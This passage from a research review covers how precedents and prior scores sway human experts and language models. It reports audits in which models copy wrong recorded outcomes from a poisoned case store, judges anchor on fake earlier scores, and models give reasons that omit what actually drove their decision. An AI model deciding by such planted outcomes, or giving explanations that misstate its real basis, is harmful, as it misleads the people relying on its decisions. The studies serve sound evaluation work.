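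Bavli and Mozer's own figures suggest a narrower reading, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. In the unguided group for punitive damages, 13 of 249 people awarded more than $50 million. Even after Bavli and Mozer cut those awards to $50 million for the analysis, these 13 people accounted for roughly 85% of the group's mean squared error. If everyone had copied the biased average of $100,000 instead of the "correct" $1 million, the resulting squared error would have been less than 1% of the group's. Almost any list that stopped a few people from awarding $50 million would therefore have passed this test, even if it badly skewed the ordinary awards.

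Bavli and Mozer checked whether the result depended on extreme values. They capped all awards at $5 million or $10 million, depending on the case, and also tried absolute instead of squared errors. Accuracy still improved, so the benefit does not come only from correcting a few extreme awards. It would probably be smaller in real courts, where judges can already reduce the most excessive awards.

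The "correct" award is open to question too. The researchers defined it as the centre of what people award without guidance, and estimated it by the median. If unguided jurors undervalue pain, a list centred on their median makes awards more consistent without making them fairer. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld raised this objection in 1995, warning that "like cases are treated alike in that all involve inappropriate damages awards". Bavli and Mozer reply that they need only two premises, that less scatter is good and that new bias is bad. Those premises are enough to compare awards with and without guidance, but not to show that either kind is right.

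The participants also didn't deliberate. Each decided alone after reading a few paragraphs, for 20 or 30 cents, while real jurors sit through a trial and then discuss the case. Discussion doesn't reliably moderate awards: in a study by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman that Bavli and Mozer cite, 27% of juries' non-zero awards matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. Members of a real jury would also all have seen the same list, so pooling their views could remove some of their individual errors but not those caused by the list.

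The trial's results favor using precedents from a single plaintiff's point of view, since a modest bias is an acceptable trade for a less random award. Like the panel, an insurer that pays thousands of awards is left with the bias, because the random variation averages out across its cases with or without precedents.

### Scores and estimates from an algorithm

Much of the evidence that software anchors people's judgements comes from experiments in which an algorithm judged the new case itself. One such algorithm, COMPAS, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and American courts have used it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In two online experiments, workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants and judged the risk for themselves.

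The first experiment had 225 participants. Those who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, so participants who saw its score would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the score by up to three points for one group and raised it by up to three for the other. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 out of 10 on average, and the second rated the same defendants at 5.96. The scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, so the difference between their average ratings was at least a third of the difference between the scores.

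The second result shows that people in the same position as those in the first experiment did not ignore the score. The first result looks like evidence that they did because that experiment measured accuracy, and a score can change many answers without making more of them right. Likewise, a study of precedents that finds no change in accuracy would not show how strongly the precedents influenced people's answers.

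Experts respond in a similar way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an algorithm's estimate on the screen. The algorithm was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had a ten-second limit per image for half of the images.

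With the algorithm's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when experts had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one. Rosbach and colleagues then fitted a version of the weighting model above to the final estimates. The fitted model gave the expert's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the algorithm's estimate 0.44. Under time pressure, the algorithm's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied less on the algorithm.

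A weight near one half is about right if the two sources are independent and equally good. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so these experts were more receptive than most. But 0.44 probably overstates the algorithm's influence. The experts' first estimates were noisy, and a second look at an image would have brought some of them closer to the truth even without the algorithm. Because the algorithm's estimates also tend to be near the truth, the fitted weight includes part of that movement.

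The experiment also shows how average error can fall while decisions get worse. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the estimate decides whether a sample qualifies. In 29 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert followed the algorithm from the wrong side of this threshold to the correct side. In 38, or about 7%, an expert followed it from the correct side to the wrong one.

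An expert working alone might estimate that a sample has 45% tumour cells when it has 27%. If an algorithm estimates 3% and she settles halfway, at 24%, her error falls from 18 points to 3. But if the minimum for accepting a sample lies between 24% and 27%, she now rejects one that she would rightly have accepted. Precedents could likewise make an estimate more accurate but lead to the wrong decision wherever a yes-or-no decision depends on that estimate, such as when a shop refuses every refund below some minimum.

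The counts of 29 and 38 are small, and no group judged the images twice without the algorithm. Some experts would have changed their answers on a second look anyway, so the algorithm may not have caused all 38 errors or all 29 corrections.

### Earlier reports and earlier comments

Radiologists usually have access to the reports on a patient's previous scans. If an earlier report missed a tumour, the next radiologist may trust that report and miss the tumour too. Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool Me Twice*, classified more than a thousand errors behind delayed diagnoses and attributed about 6% to reliance on the previous report and about 5% to failure to consult earlier examinations. Telling radiologists to ignore earlier scans and reports would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

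The study has no comparison group that read the same scans without the earlier report, and the classification relies on hindsight. An overlooked tumour may also be hard to see, so two radiologists could miss it independently. These radiologists read a real past judgement, but it was about the same patient rather than similar scans of other patients.

Programmers face a comparable situation when they review a colleague's code, since they can usually see other reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether such a comment narrows a reviewer's attention. Each of the 85 developers reviewed one of two short pieces of code, both of which had three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. If the comment narrowed their attention, they should have found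 the other bug of that type more often than the developers who saw no such comment, and the third bug less often.

In one piece of code, the paired bugs would crash the program if another part of it passed in an empty value, a type of bug that reviewers seldom look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second such bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. For the third bug, an ordinary logic error, the figures were 14 of 21 (67%) and 14 of 17 (82%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other piece of code, the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers look for anyway, and it made no detectable difference to how often developers found either kind of bug.

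Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments serve as reminders and do not keep reviewers from noticing other defects. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because 38 reviews are too few to rule out either a large drop in the odds of finding the third bug or a doubling of them.

The developers saw another person's remark on the code in front of them, not a past case or an algorithm's output. The remark named a kind of fault to check for, and the developers judged the rest of the code themselves. A precedent might help in the same way if its record lists the earlier clerk's steps as well as the outcome, though the experiment didn't test that.

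## What similar images do to medical diagnosis

A doctor using an image retrieval system opens a new image and, in some systems, marks the suspicious region. The system returns the closest matches from other patients, usually with their confirmed diagnoses. The doctor then has to decide whether her patient has the same disease as any of those patients.

Several studies have measured how doctors' diagnoses change when they see similar past cases. These studies vary whether doctors see retrieved cases but not which cases the system retrieves, so their results combine the benefit of good matches with the harm of bad ones.

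### Skin lesions

*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest gain in dermatology. Nine doctors at a Zurich hospital, one experienced dermatologist and eight residents, each diagnosed 100 images of skin lesions, choosing from seven diagnoses that included melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and ordinary moles. After a day's break, they saw the same images again, turned upside down, next to the six closest matches from the store, each with a coloured border showing its diagnosis.

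Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and all nine doctors improved. They mistook 81 other lesions for melanoma, down from 171, and missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21. On a five-point scale, their confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 when they were right, but only from 2.72 to 2.90 when they were wrong. The study had no control group that looked at the images twice without help, but a second look alone is unlikely to have added 23 points.

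Showing a doctor six similar images labelled with their diagnoses comes close to recommending a diagnosis. A program that picked the most common diagnosis among the six would have been right about 89% of the time. Seven of the nine doctors were right less often, even when they could see the six images.

A larger experiment removed this implicit vote. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) had 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists, diagnose the same kinds of lesion without help and then with one of several kinds of support. When they saw an AI system's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing similar images selected by the same system did not improve their accuracy. The screen showed the four closest images for each of the seven diagnoses, so users could not infer a diagnosis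 by counting the labels. They spent 16.5 seconds on a lesion with this display, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer images as they went on.

The two studies also used different software, screens and participants, which may explain the contrast. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the gain in Zurich came from the labels, and less from comparing the images.

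### Lung and eye scans

Most of the radiology studies concern CT scans of diseases that inflame and scar the lungs, which even experienced radiologists find hard to tell apart. The gains in accuracy vary widely. Pogarell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, had three novices read 50 scans. They got 18%, 28% and 44% right without help, and 84%, 82% and 90% with the system. But the system also included a textbook and let them narrow the results by clinical facts such as smoking, so the gain can't be attributed to the similar scans alone. Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*, tested retrieval on rare diseases, where residents' accuracy rose from 18.4% to 33.6%.

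Retrieval may also save time. Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation*, found that eight radiologists read scans 31.3% faster with a retrieval tool. They had read 27 scans without it, and read 27 different ones with it 9 to 15 months later, so some of the saving may come from practice. Across all scans, accuracy was 44.9% without the tool and 46.7% with it. The "overall" accuracy figures in the abstract, 34.7% and 42.2%, cover only the scans for which the radiologists looked something up. The tool matched visible patterns and suggested diseases that might cause them, and its stored scans did not yet have curated diagnoses.

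*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) reports as its main result that two residents improved from 10 correct readings out of 28 (35.7%) to 15 (53.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.302), and it compares two different sets of patients. When the residents reread the first set six weeks later and had to use retrieval, they got 13 of 28 right (46.4%), and all three extra correct answers came from one resident. The tool was a Siemens application built into the company's commercial viewing software, which appears to contradict the statement by Spada and colleagues that no commercial system exists.

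In those two sessions, the median time the residents spent looking at the patient's own scan fell from 104 seconds to 54, while the time they spent on the tool and other references rose from 31 seconds to 81. The drop could mean that precedents make people inspect the new case less closely, but practice probably explains part of it. The residents had seen these scans before, and their viewing time also fell, from 88.5 seconds to 70, between two sessions in which they were free to use the tool or not.

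*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is the most convincing radiology study because it has more readers and a fairer comparison. In it, 36 radiologists each read eight MRI scans of lesions in or around the eye, four with a retrieval tool and four without. Each scan had three readings with the tool and three without, and the radiologists could use Google and reference sites in both conditions. Accuracy was 63.2% without the tool and 73.6% with it (p = 0.049), and average reading time hardly differed.

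Rumberger and colleagues put more weight on a larger difference, between 55.9% accuracy for readings that used only ordinary references and 70.6% for those that used only the retrieval tool. That comparison excludes scans the radiologists diagnosed without looking anything up. The group without the tool had 43 such readings, about 80% of them correct, while the group with the tool had only 11. Excluding them removes many easy successes from the group without the tool, so the ten-point difference is the better estimate.

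### What agreement between doctors measures

If retrieval makes diagnoses more uniform, doctors who read the same scan should agree more often. The usual measure is κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two doctors agree on 70% of scans and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

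Gassner and colleagues report that κ rose from 0.35 to 0.66 and describe this as better agreement between raters. But each doctor had a different set of images, so κ could not have measured agreement between them. It probably compares each doctor's diagnoses with the confirmed ones. With accuracies of 62.2% and 84.9%, that would imply chance agreement of about 42% and 56%, which is plausible when most of the lesions are moles. If κ does compare diagnoses this way, it is a second measure of accuracy and does not measure whether the doctors' diagnoses became more alike.

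Doctors agreed more after seeing similar scans in a lung study by Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2021), *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*. Eight physicians diagnosed 80 test scans before and after seeing the three most similar scans for each, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, in *deep learning can improve the diagnostic accuracy of interstitial lung disease*. Their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and their agreement, measured by a version of κ for more than two readers, rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Spada and colleagues list a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which nine readers also became more accurate and agreed more with each other.

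Such a rise in agreement can happen because doctors independently become more accurate or because they copy the same answer. If two doctors judge whether a disease is present or absent, and each is right 60% of the time independently of the other, they agree on 52% of patients. If both improve to 85% and stay independent, they agree on 74.5%, because there is only one right answer. If they instead both copy a retrieved label that is right 85% of the time, they are just as accurate but agree on every patient. Both doctors are wrong on 2.25% of patients when they are independent, and on 15% when they copy the label. A second opinion would therefore catch most of one doctor's errors if the doctors are independent, but none if they copy the same label.

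A rough calculation suggests that greater accuracy could explain the whole rise in agreement in the lung study. It assumes four equally common diseases, because the store held four main ones, and doctors who err independently and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong answers. Two doctors with accuracy *p* then agree in *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/3 of cases. As *p* rises from 46.1% to 60.9%, κ rises from 0.08 to 0.23. Both κ values are much too low, because real doctors find the same scans difficult and tend to make the same mistakes, but the increase of 0.15 matches the study's. The physicians may still have converged on wrong labels in a small group of cases, which an overall figure like this might not reveal.

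### When the matches are wrong

Only cases with misleading matches can separate the two explanations, and such cases are not rare. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* reports the five closest matches for each of 25 test scans. For scans showing lung disease other than the scarring and inflammatory kind, only 64% of the matches belonged to the same broad group. In the Zurich system, 95% of the matches for a mole were moles, but only 69% of the matches for a melanoma, where a mistake would be more dangerous, were melanomas.

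Gassner and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm done by similar images. Across 900 readings, the doctors corrected 224 wrong diagnoses on the second look and changed 20 correct ones to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20, the new diagnosis was the most common one among the six matches.

Twelve is small next to 224 partly because the most common label was wrong in only about 95 of the 900 readings. If the doctors started with the right answer in 62% of those, as they did overall, they had about 59 right answers to lose and gave up 12, or a fifth. The share would be higher if these lesions were harder than average, which is likely. By the same estimate, the doctors corrected up to three quarters of their wrong answers when the most common label was right. So they did not follow the labels blindly. The count of 12 also leaves out doctors who were wrong at first and then saw misleading matches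 that confirmed their mistake.

In the eye study, accuracy was higher with the tool for 21 of the 48 scans, the same for 18 and lower for 9. For three scans, it fell from two correct readings out of three to none. Luck alone can produce such drops. If half of all radiologists would read a scan correctly with or without the tool, a drop like this would happen about 5% of the time, or roughly twice in 48 scans. Rumberger and colleagues found no clear link between how well the program retrieved a given disease and how accurately radiologists diagnosed it, but they could have missed a link because they had only 288 readings spread over 20 diseases. They say they did not evaluate the harm from confusing or irrelevant matches.

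Neither they nor Gassner, Röhrich or Böttcher and their colleagues report accuracy separately for all the readings in which retrieval was wrong. Tschandl and colleagues deliberately tested bad support by altering the AI system's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. 155 people whose accuracy had risen by a median of 9.5 percentage points with correct output lost 6.3 points when it was altered. Experts lost accuracy too. None of these studies did the same with precedents, for example by replacing some matches with similar-looking cases of a different disease.

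### Judging first and seeing both sides

One way to limit the influence of precedents is to have doctors record a diagnosis before they see any, and then show them cases with each possible diagnosis. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 16 orthopaedists (ten specialists and six residents), who looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. For each X-ray, the doctor first recorded a diagnosis and her confidence in it. The program then showed her the two most similar X-rays with the diagnosis she had chosen and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. It gave no diagnosis of its own, and she could change her answer.

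The doctors' accuracy went from 78.8% to 80.9% (p = 0.53). They changed only 16 of 288 decisions, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. A split at least that uneven would come up about one time in five if each change were equally likely to help or harm. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming an effect of this size would take about 6,000 decisions.

The doctors' confidence changed more often than their diagnoses did. It rose about twice as often as it fell, although the average increase was small and could be due to chance. Of the 61 diagnoses that were wrong at first, 50 stayed wrong. Residents rated the similar cases more useful than specialists did, but six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the six residents did. Doctors' opinions of such a tool are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them.

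The display may encourage unwarranted confidence because it always shows two cases that support the doctor's first answer and one that contradicts it. A doctor who reports a fracture sees two fractured spines and one intact one, while a colleague who calls the same X-ray normal sees the reverse, so both can feel confirmed even though one of them must be wrong. Showing an equal number of cases for each diagnosis would remove this bias.

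A balanced display can still mislead if the most similar past cases have a different diagnosis from the new case. Cabitza and colleagues describe a hard-to-see fracture whose X-ray looked most like stored X-rays of spines without fractures, and an intact spine whose X-ray looked most like that of a fractured one. They don't report how many doctors changed their answers on these two cases.

The method is meant to keep doctors from relying too much on software, and the small number of changed decisions is consistent with that. But no comparison group saw an ordinary list of matches or an AI system's verdict, so the experiment can't show that the method reduced reliance. The doctors may have had little use for the cases. The skin experiment that showed four images for every diagnosis also favoured no answer, and it didn't improve accuracy either. Together, the results suggest that a display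 without a favoured answer gives up much of the benefit of retrieval. That would be a sensible trade if the matches are often wrong, but not if they are as reliable as the Zurich system's.

### Test collections and hospital archives

All of these studies had few readers, few cases or both, and most used stores that experts had prepared. The Zurich store had a tissue analysis for more than half of its images, and follow-up, expert consensus or specialized microscopy for the rest. Its test images came from the same collection, which makes good matches easier to find. The eye study included only patients with a confirmed diagnosis, a visible lesion and adequate scans from before treatment. Tschandl and colleagues excluded cases with ambiguous tissue reports from their test images.

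The doctors in most of these tests also had little or no information beyond the image. In a clinic, the patient's history and laboratory results could expose a misleading match or make a good one less necessary.

An ordinary hospital archive holds far more scans, but often a scan's only diagnosis is the one in the radiologist's original report. Spada and colleagues describe such reports as often incomplete or inconsistent. Searching such an archive might therefore help doctors less than these studies suggest.

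## How past decisions move a language model's decision

The medical studies didn't test what happens when precedents mislead. This is easier to test with a language model, which can decide the same request repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. A researcher can therefore change one detail of a precedent and keep everything else the same. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with refund, warranty and claim requests.

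### The hot-water refund

In one request, a guest rents a flat through Airbnb for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports it on the first day with a video. The host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour, and the guest stays. The policy, which the team paraphrased from Airbnb's own, covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so it could support either approving or denying the request. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six attempts when given no precedents.

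The team also wrote six near-copies of the request. Three are weak cases, which the rules say to deny: the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests left the hot tap running for an hour, or they complained three weeks after leaving and had no evidence. The other three are strong cases, which the rules say to approve: the host cancelled the day before arrival, the flat had no hot water at all in winter, or it had no running water. DeepSeek then decided the original request again, shown alongside either the three weak cases or the three strong ones.

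| Precedents shown | Recorded outcome | Approvals in six attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 3 |
| Three weak cases | Denied | 0 |
| Three weak cases | Approved | 6 |
| Three weak cases | Hidden | 6 |
| Three strong cases | Hidden | 0 |

Changing the weak cases' outcomes from "denied" to "approved" turned six refusals into refunds. More surprisingly, when the outcomes were hidden (last two rows), the weak cases led to approval and the strong ones to refusal. Ten minutes of hot water sounds like a small complaint next to a flat with no water, and DeepSeek called it "a minor inconvenience" after seeing the strong cases.

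### Two separate effects

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on 65 requests under nine public policies, including those of Steam, Best Buy and the US tax authority. They measured two effects. The label effect, *L*, is the change in the approval rate when the same three precedents say "approved" instead of "denied". The facts contrast, *F*, is the change when strong cases replace weak ones and all outcomes are hidden. If *A* is the approval rate for a given set of facts and outcomes, then

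*L* = ½ [*A*(strong, approved) − *A*(strong, denied)] + ½ [*A*(weak, approved) − *A*(weak, denied)]

*F* = *A*(strong, hidden) − *A*(weak, hidden)

A model that decided only by the written rules would score zero on both. DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Recorded outcome | Three strong cases | Three weak cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Hidden | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

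The label effect is 39.1 percentage points (half of 33.6 + 44.6), and the facts contrast is −23.8 points (before rounding). Each had the same sign under all nine policies.

The two effects work against each other when the records are correct. The approval rate was 40.0% with strong cases marked "approved" and 32.1% with weak cases marked "denied", a difference of only 8 points. When the records are wrong, the effects add up. The approval rate was 76.7% with weak cases marked "approved" and 6.4% with strong cases marked "denied", a difference of 70 points. A team that tested its system only with correct records might conclude that the choice of precedents hardly matters, and then get very different decisions from a few incorrect records.

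Recorded outcomes can also improve the model's decisions. Three people who didn't know what DeepSeek had seen judged 40 of the requests and agreed on an answer to each. Compared with when it saw no precedents, DeepSeek agreed with them 20.5 points more often when the recorded outcomes matched their answer, and 18.6 points less often when the outcomes contradicted it. Their answers are only a rough standard, because the policy doesn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests.

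### Smaller and larger models

Three Claude and three GPT models decided the same 65 requests. Many of the original near-copies differed from the request on a rule that wasn't in dispute, so the team also wrote a second set that differed only on the disputed point. The table gives both effects in percentage points for each set. Parentheses mark results that could be due to chance.

| Model | Label effect, original set | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, original set | Facts contrast, second set |
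| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Within each family, the smallest model (Haiku or Luna) followed the recorded outcomes most. The largest models, Opus and Sol, showed no positive label effect, and with the second set Sol moved slightly away from the recorded outcomes. The facts contrast did not shrink in the same way as model size increased, and it was negative for all six Claude and GPT models with both sets.

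The team had picked requests that were hard for DeepSeek, so many of them may have been easy for the larger models. Sol matched the human answer in 94.9% of its decisions without precedents. But its answers could still shift, since its approval rate on these requests moved by 41 percentage points when the facts of the precedents changed. An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. With the second set, marking the precedents "approved" made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

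On a separate set of fictional policies, having DeepSeek write out its reasoning before answering reduced its label effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

### Near-copies and a store full of errors

Recorded outcomes had much less influence when the precedents were less similar to the request. When DeepSeek was given near-copies of the request, the label effect was 39.6 points in this run. When it was given near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was 6.3 points, which could be due to chance. Earlier work by Lyu and colleagues, which the audit cites, found that models copy answers from examples that closely resemble the new input, even when those answers are wrong.

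In these tests, the researchers chose the precedents. In a more realistic test, they put all 780 near-copies in a store and had BM25, the keyword method, pick three for each request. When they reversed every recorded outcome in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate shifted by 24.9 points towards the reversed outcomes. When they also removed a request's own near-copies from the store, the shift was still 15.6 points, so errors can spread even if the store holds no near-copy of the new request.

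Reversing the outcomes produced no detectable shift of this kind in Opus or Sol. But when the records were correct, retrieval lowered agreement with the human answer by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol, compared with seeing no precedents. The facts of the cases seem to cause most of this drop, so correcting the stored outcomes would not solve the problem for these two models.

These effects may not be the same size at an ordinary refund desk. Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests with an AI assistant and kept only the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four attempts. If recorded outcomes had no influence on the other 245, the average label effect over all 310 would be about 8 points. Four attempts also identified borderline requests only roughly. Over 34 further attempts per request, DeepSeek approved only 24 of the 65 between 25% and 75% of the time. The label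 effect was about as large on the other 41 as on those 24 (41.5 and 35.1 points), so it isn't limited to the most evenly balanced requests.

The researchers also wrote the precedents, and a real store of past cases may rarely hold three near-copies of a new request that all have the same outcome. The sample is also small, with only nine policies. If each policy counts as a single observation, several of the smaller effects could be due to chance, though DeepSeek's main label effect is unlikely to be.

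### Why hiding the outcomes does not make cases neutral

Leaving recorded outcomes out of past cases prevents those outcomes from misleading a model, but the facts contrast shows that the facts of the cases can still influence its decision. Compared with a search that returned nothing, strong cases without outcomes lowered approval in all six Claude and GPT models when the cases differed from the request only on the disputed point. Weak cases without outcomes raised approval in five of the six models with at least one of the two sets.

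Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations but don't choose between them. In the first, which they call discriminative inference, the model compares the request with the strong cases and counts anything missing against it, whether or not the rules require it. The model would then reject a request from a guest who had some hot water because guests in the strong cases had none, even though the policy doesn't require a total failure. The other is a contrast bias, in which strong cases make the model stricter about approval, much as a good essay may get a lower mark when it is graded after several excellent ones.

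Making the model name the rule behind each objection could expose an invented requirement, but it might not help if the model applies the right rule too strictly, so the two problems might need different remedies.

In DeepSeek, the audit found almost the same contrast for requests that people would approve and requests they would deny (−24.6 and −25.0 points), which doesn't favour either explanation. An older experiment gives some support to the raised-bar explanation. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models rate how well passages answered a search query. The models generally gave the same fairly relevant passages lower scores after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. LLaMa2-70B showed the opposite pattern in the longest batches.

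The audit's other results are mixed, and both mechanisms may be at work. DeepSeek's facts contrast was still −16.7 points when the precedents were near-copies of a different request, which offer fewer details to compare one by one. That fits a raised bar. But in five of the six Claude and GPT models, the contrast was larger with the second set of near-copies, which differ from the request only on the disputed point and make the missing fact easy to spot. That fits discriminative inference.

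### Earlier scores and verdicts

A model can also see an earlier judgement of the item it is judging. Companies use language models to grade text or check messages, and a revised item may come back with its old score attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they told the models in the prompt that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark.

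Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores dropped the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Part of the effect may come from the information that the text had failed before, rather than from the earlier score itself. On one text that the team examined closely, GPT-4.1 went from probably giving a 5 to almost certainly giving a 4, whatever the earlier score was, though on another text the earlier score also had an effect.

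The team then used real messages that people had already classified as allowed, doubtful or prohibited. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older program had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the program's wrong answer and 11.3% when the prompt included it. The researchers also attached a false earlier answer to messages that the program had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 switched to the false answer on 17 of the 167 that it otherwise got right. A second check is therefore much less useful when the checker can see the first result, as with radiologists who read an earlier report.

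*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether verdicts on other items affect the next one. Like these experiments, it did not vary a retrieved case. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common answer over ten attempts differed from its most common answer in a fresh conversation. The figure was 29% for code and 6% for meals. Some of those answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, because the models don't always give the same answer.

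The shift was about twice as large on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, and five earlier questions had about as much effect as fifty. Starting a new conversation for each item removes the influence of earlier questions, at some extra cost. It doesn't remove the influence of precedents, because a retrieval system deliberately adds them to the new conversation.

### Warning the model

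A simpler approach is to tell the model to be careful. Yao and colleagues tried two instructions on DeepSeek, whose label effect was 39.0 points in that run. Telling the model that past decisions might contain mistakes and that it should decide by the written criteria lowered the effect to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all lowered the effect only to 29.1 points. The difference between the two results is small enough that it may be due to chance.

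The audit doesn't establish why the warnings fell short, but DeepSeek's stated reasons suggest a possible cause. When it approved the hot-water refund after seeing weak cases marked "approved", the sampled reason didn't mention the precedents. It cited the rule about amenities that don't work, which can support either answer. If the recorded outcomes influence how the model reads an unclear rule, telling it to follow the rules won't remove that influence, because it is already applying a rule.

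But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what influenced its decision. In *Judge AI*, the legal scholars Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same war-crimes appeal 100 times, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported it, and 22 percentage points less often when the precedent went against it. In a later version, the prompt asked the model to take sympathy into account. The precedent then had no clear effect on its decisions, but GPT-4o still cited the precedent in 89% of its explanations.

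Kapetanovic and colleagues also got mixed results from a warning. When GPT-4.1 scored a single text, telling it to disregard earlier scores did not reduce the drop (0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without). Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. On the messages, false earlier answers had cut accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. The warning brought the average loss to zero, but 7 of 163 correct answers still changed to the false one. A company that relies on a warning would have to test it on its own task. Leaving out an irrelevant score is safer than relying on a warning, but a company that leaves out precedents also loses any benefit they bring.

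### Where precedents do better than rules

In Posner and Saran's experiment, following the precedent was legally proper, and GPT-4o did so more than the 31 US federal judges who had decided the same appeal in an earlier study. Yao and colleagues treat the influence of a recorded outcome as a distortion because, in their task, decisions are supposed to follow the written policy. Online communities often have vague written rules, and their past decisions may show more clearly what members accept.

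In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared the two kinds of guidance in five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to decide whether moderators would keep or remove a comment. The other two groups differed in whether members had been targets of online abuse, and their task was to rate how toxic a post was from 1 to 5. The right answer was the moderators' actual decision for the Reddit task and the group's average rating for the toxicity task. In all, 95 people took part, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks.

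Some participants worked from the written rules. Others saw the 15 past cases closest to the new one by embedding similarity, each with its outcome, and marked whether each case applied. A case applied if it was similar enough to the new one, in the respects that matter, to support the same decision. The most common outcome among the applicable cases became the decision, and ties went to the outcome of the closest case. GPT-4 Turbo judged each of the 15 cases in a separate prompt, and the decision was chosen the same way.

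The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with rules, in percentage points. Parentheses again mark results that could be due to chance.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, raters who had seen abuse but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
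| r/AmItheAsshole | (+3.3) | (+10.6) |

Precedents did better in four of the five groups, both for people and for the model. Some of the human results rest on very little data. The r/Coronavirus figure, for example, comes from only ten comments. Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators are lenient even in doubtful cases, which leaves less for precedents to clarify.

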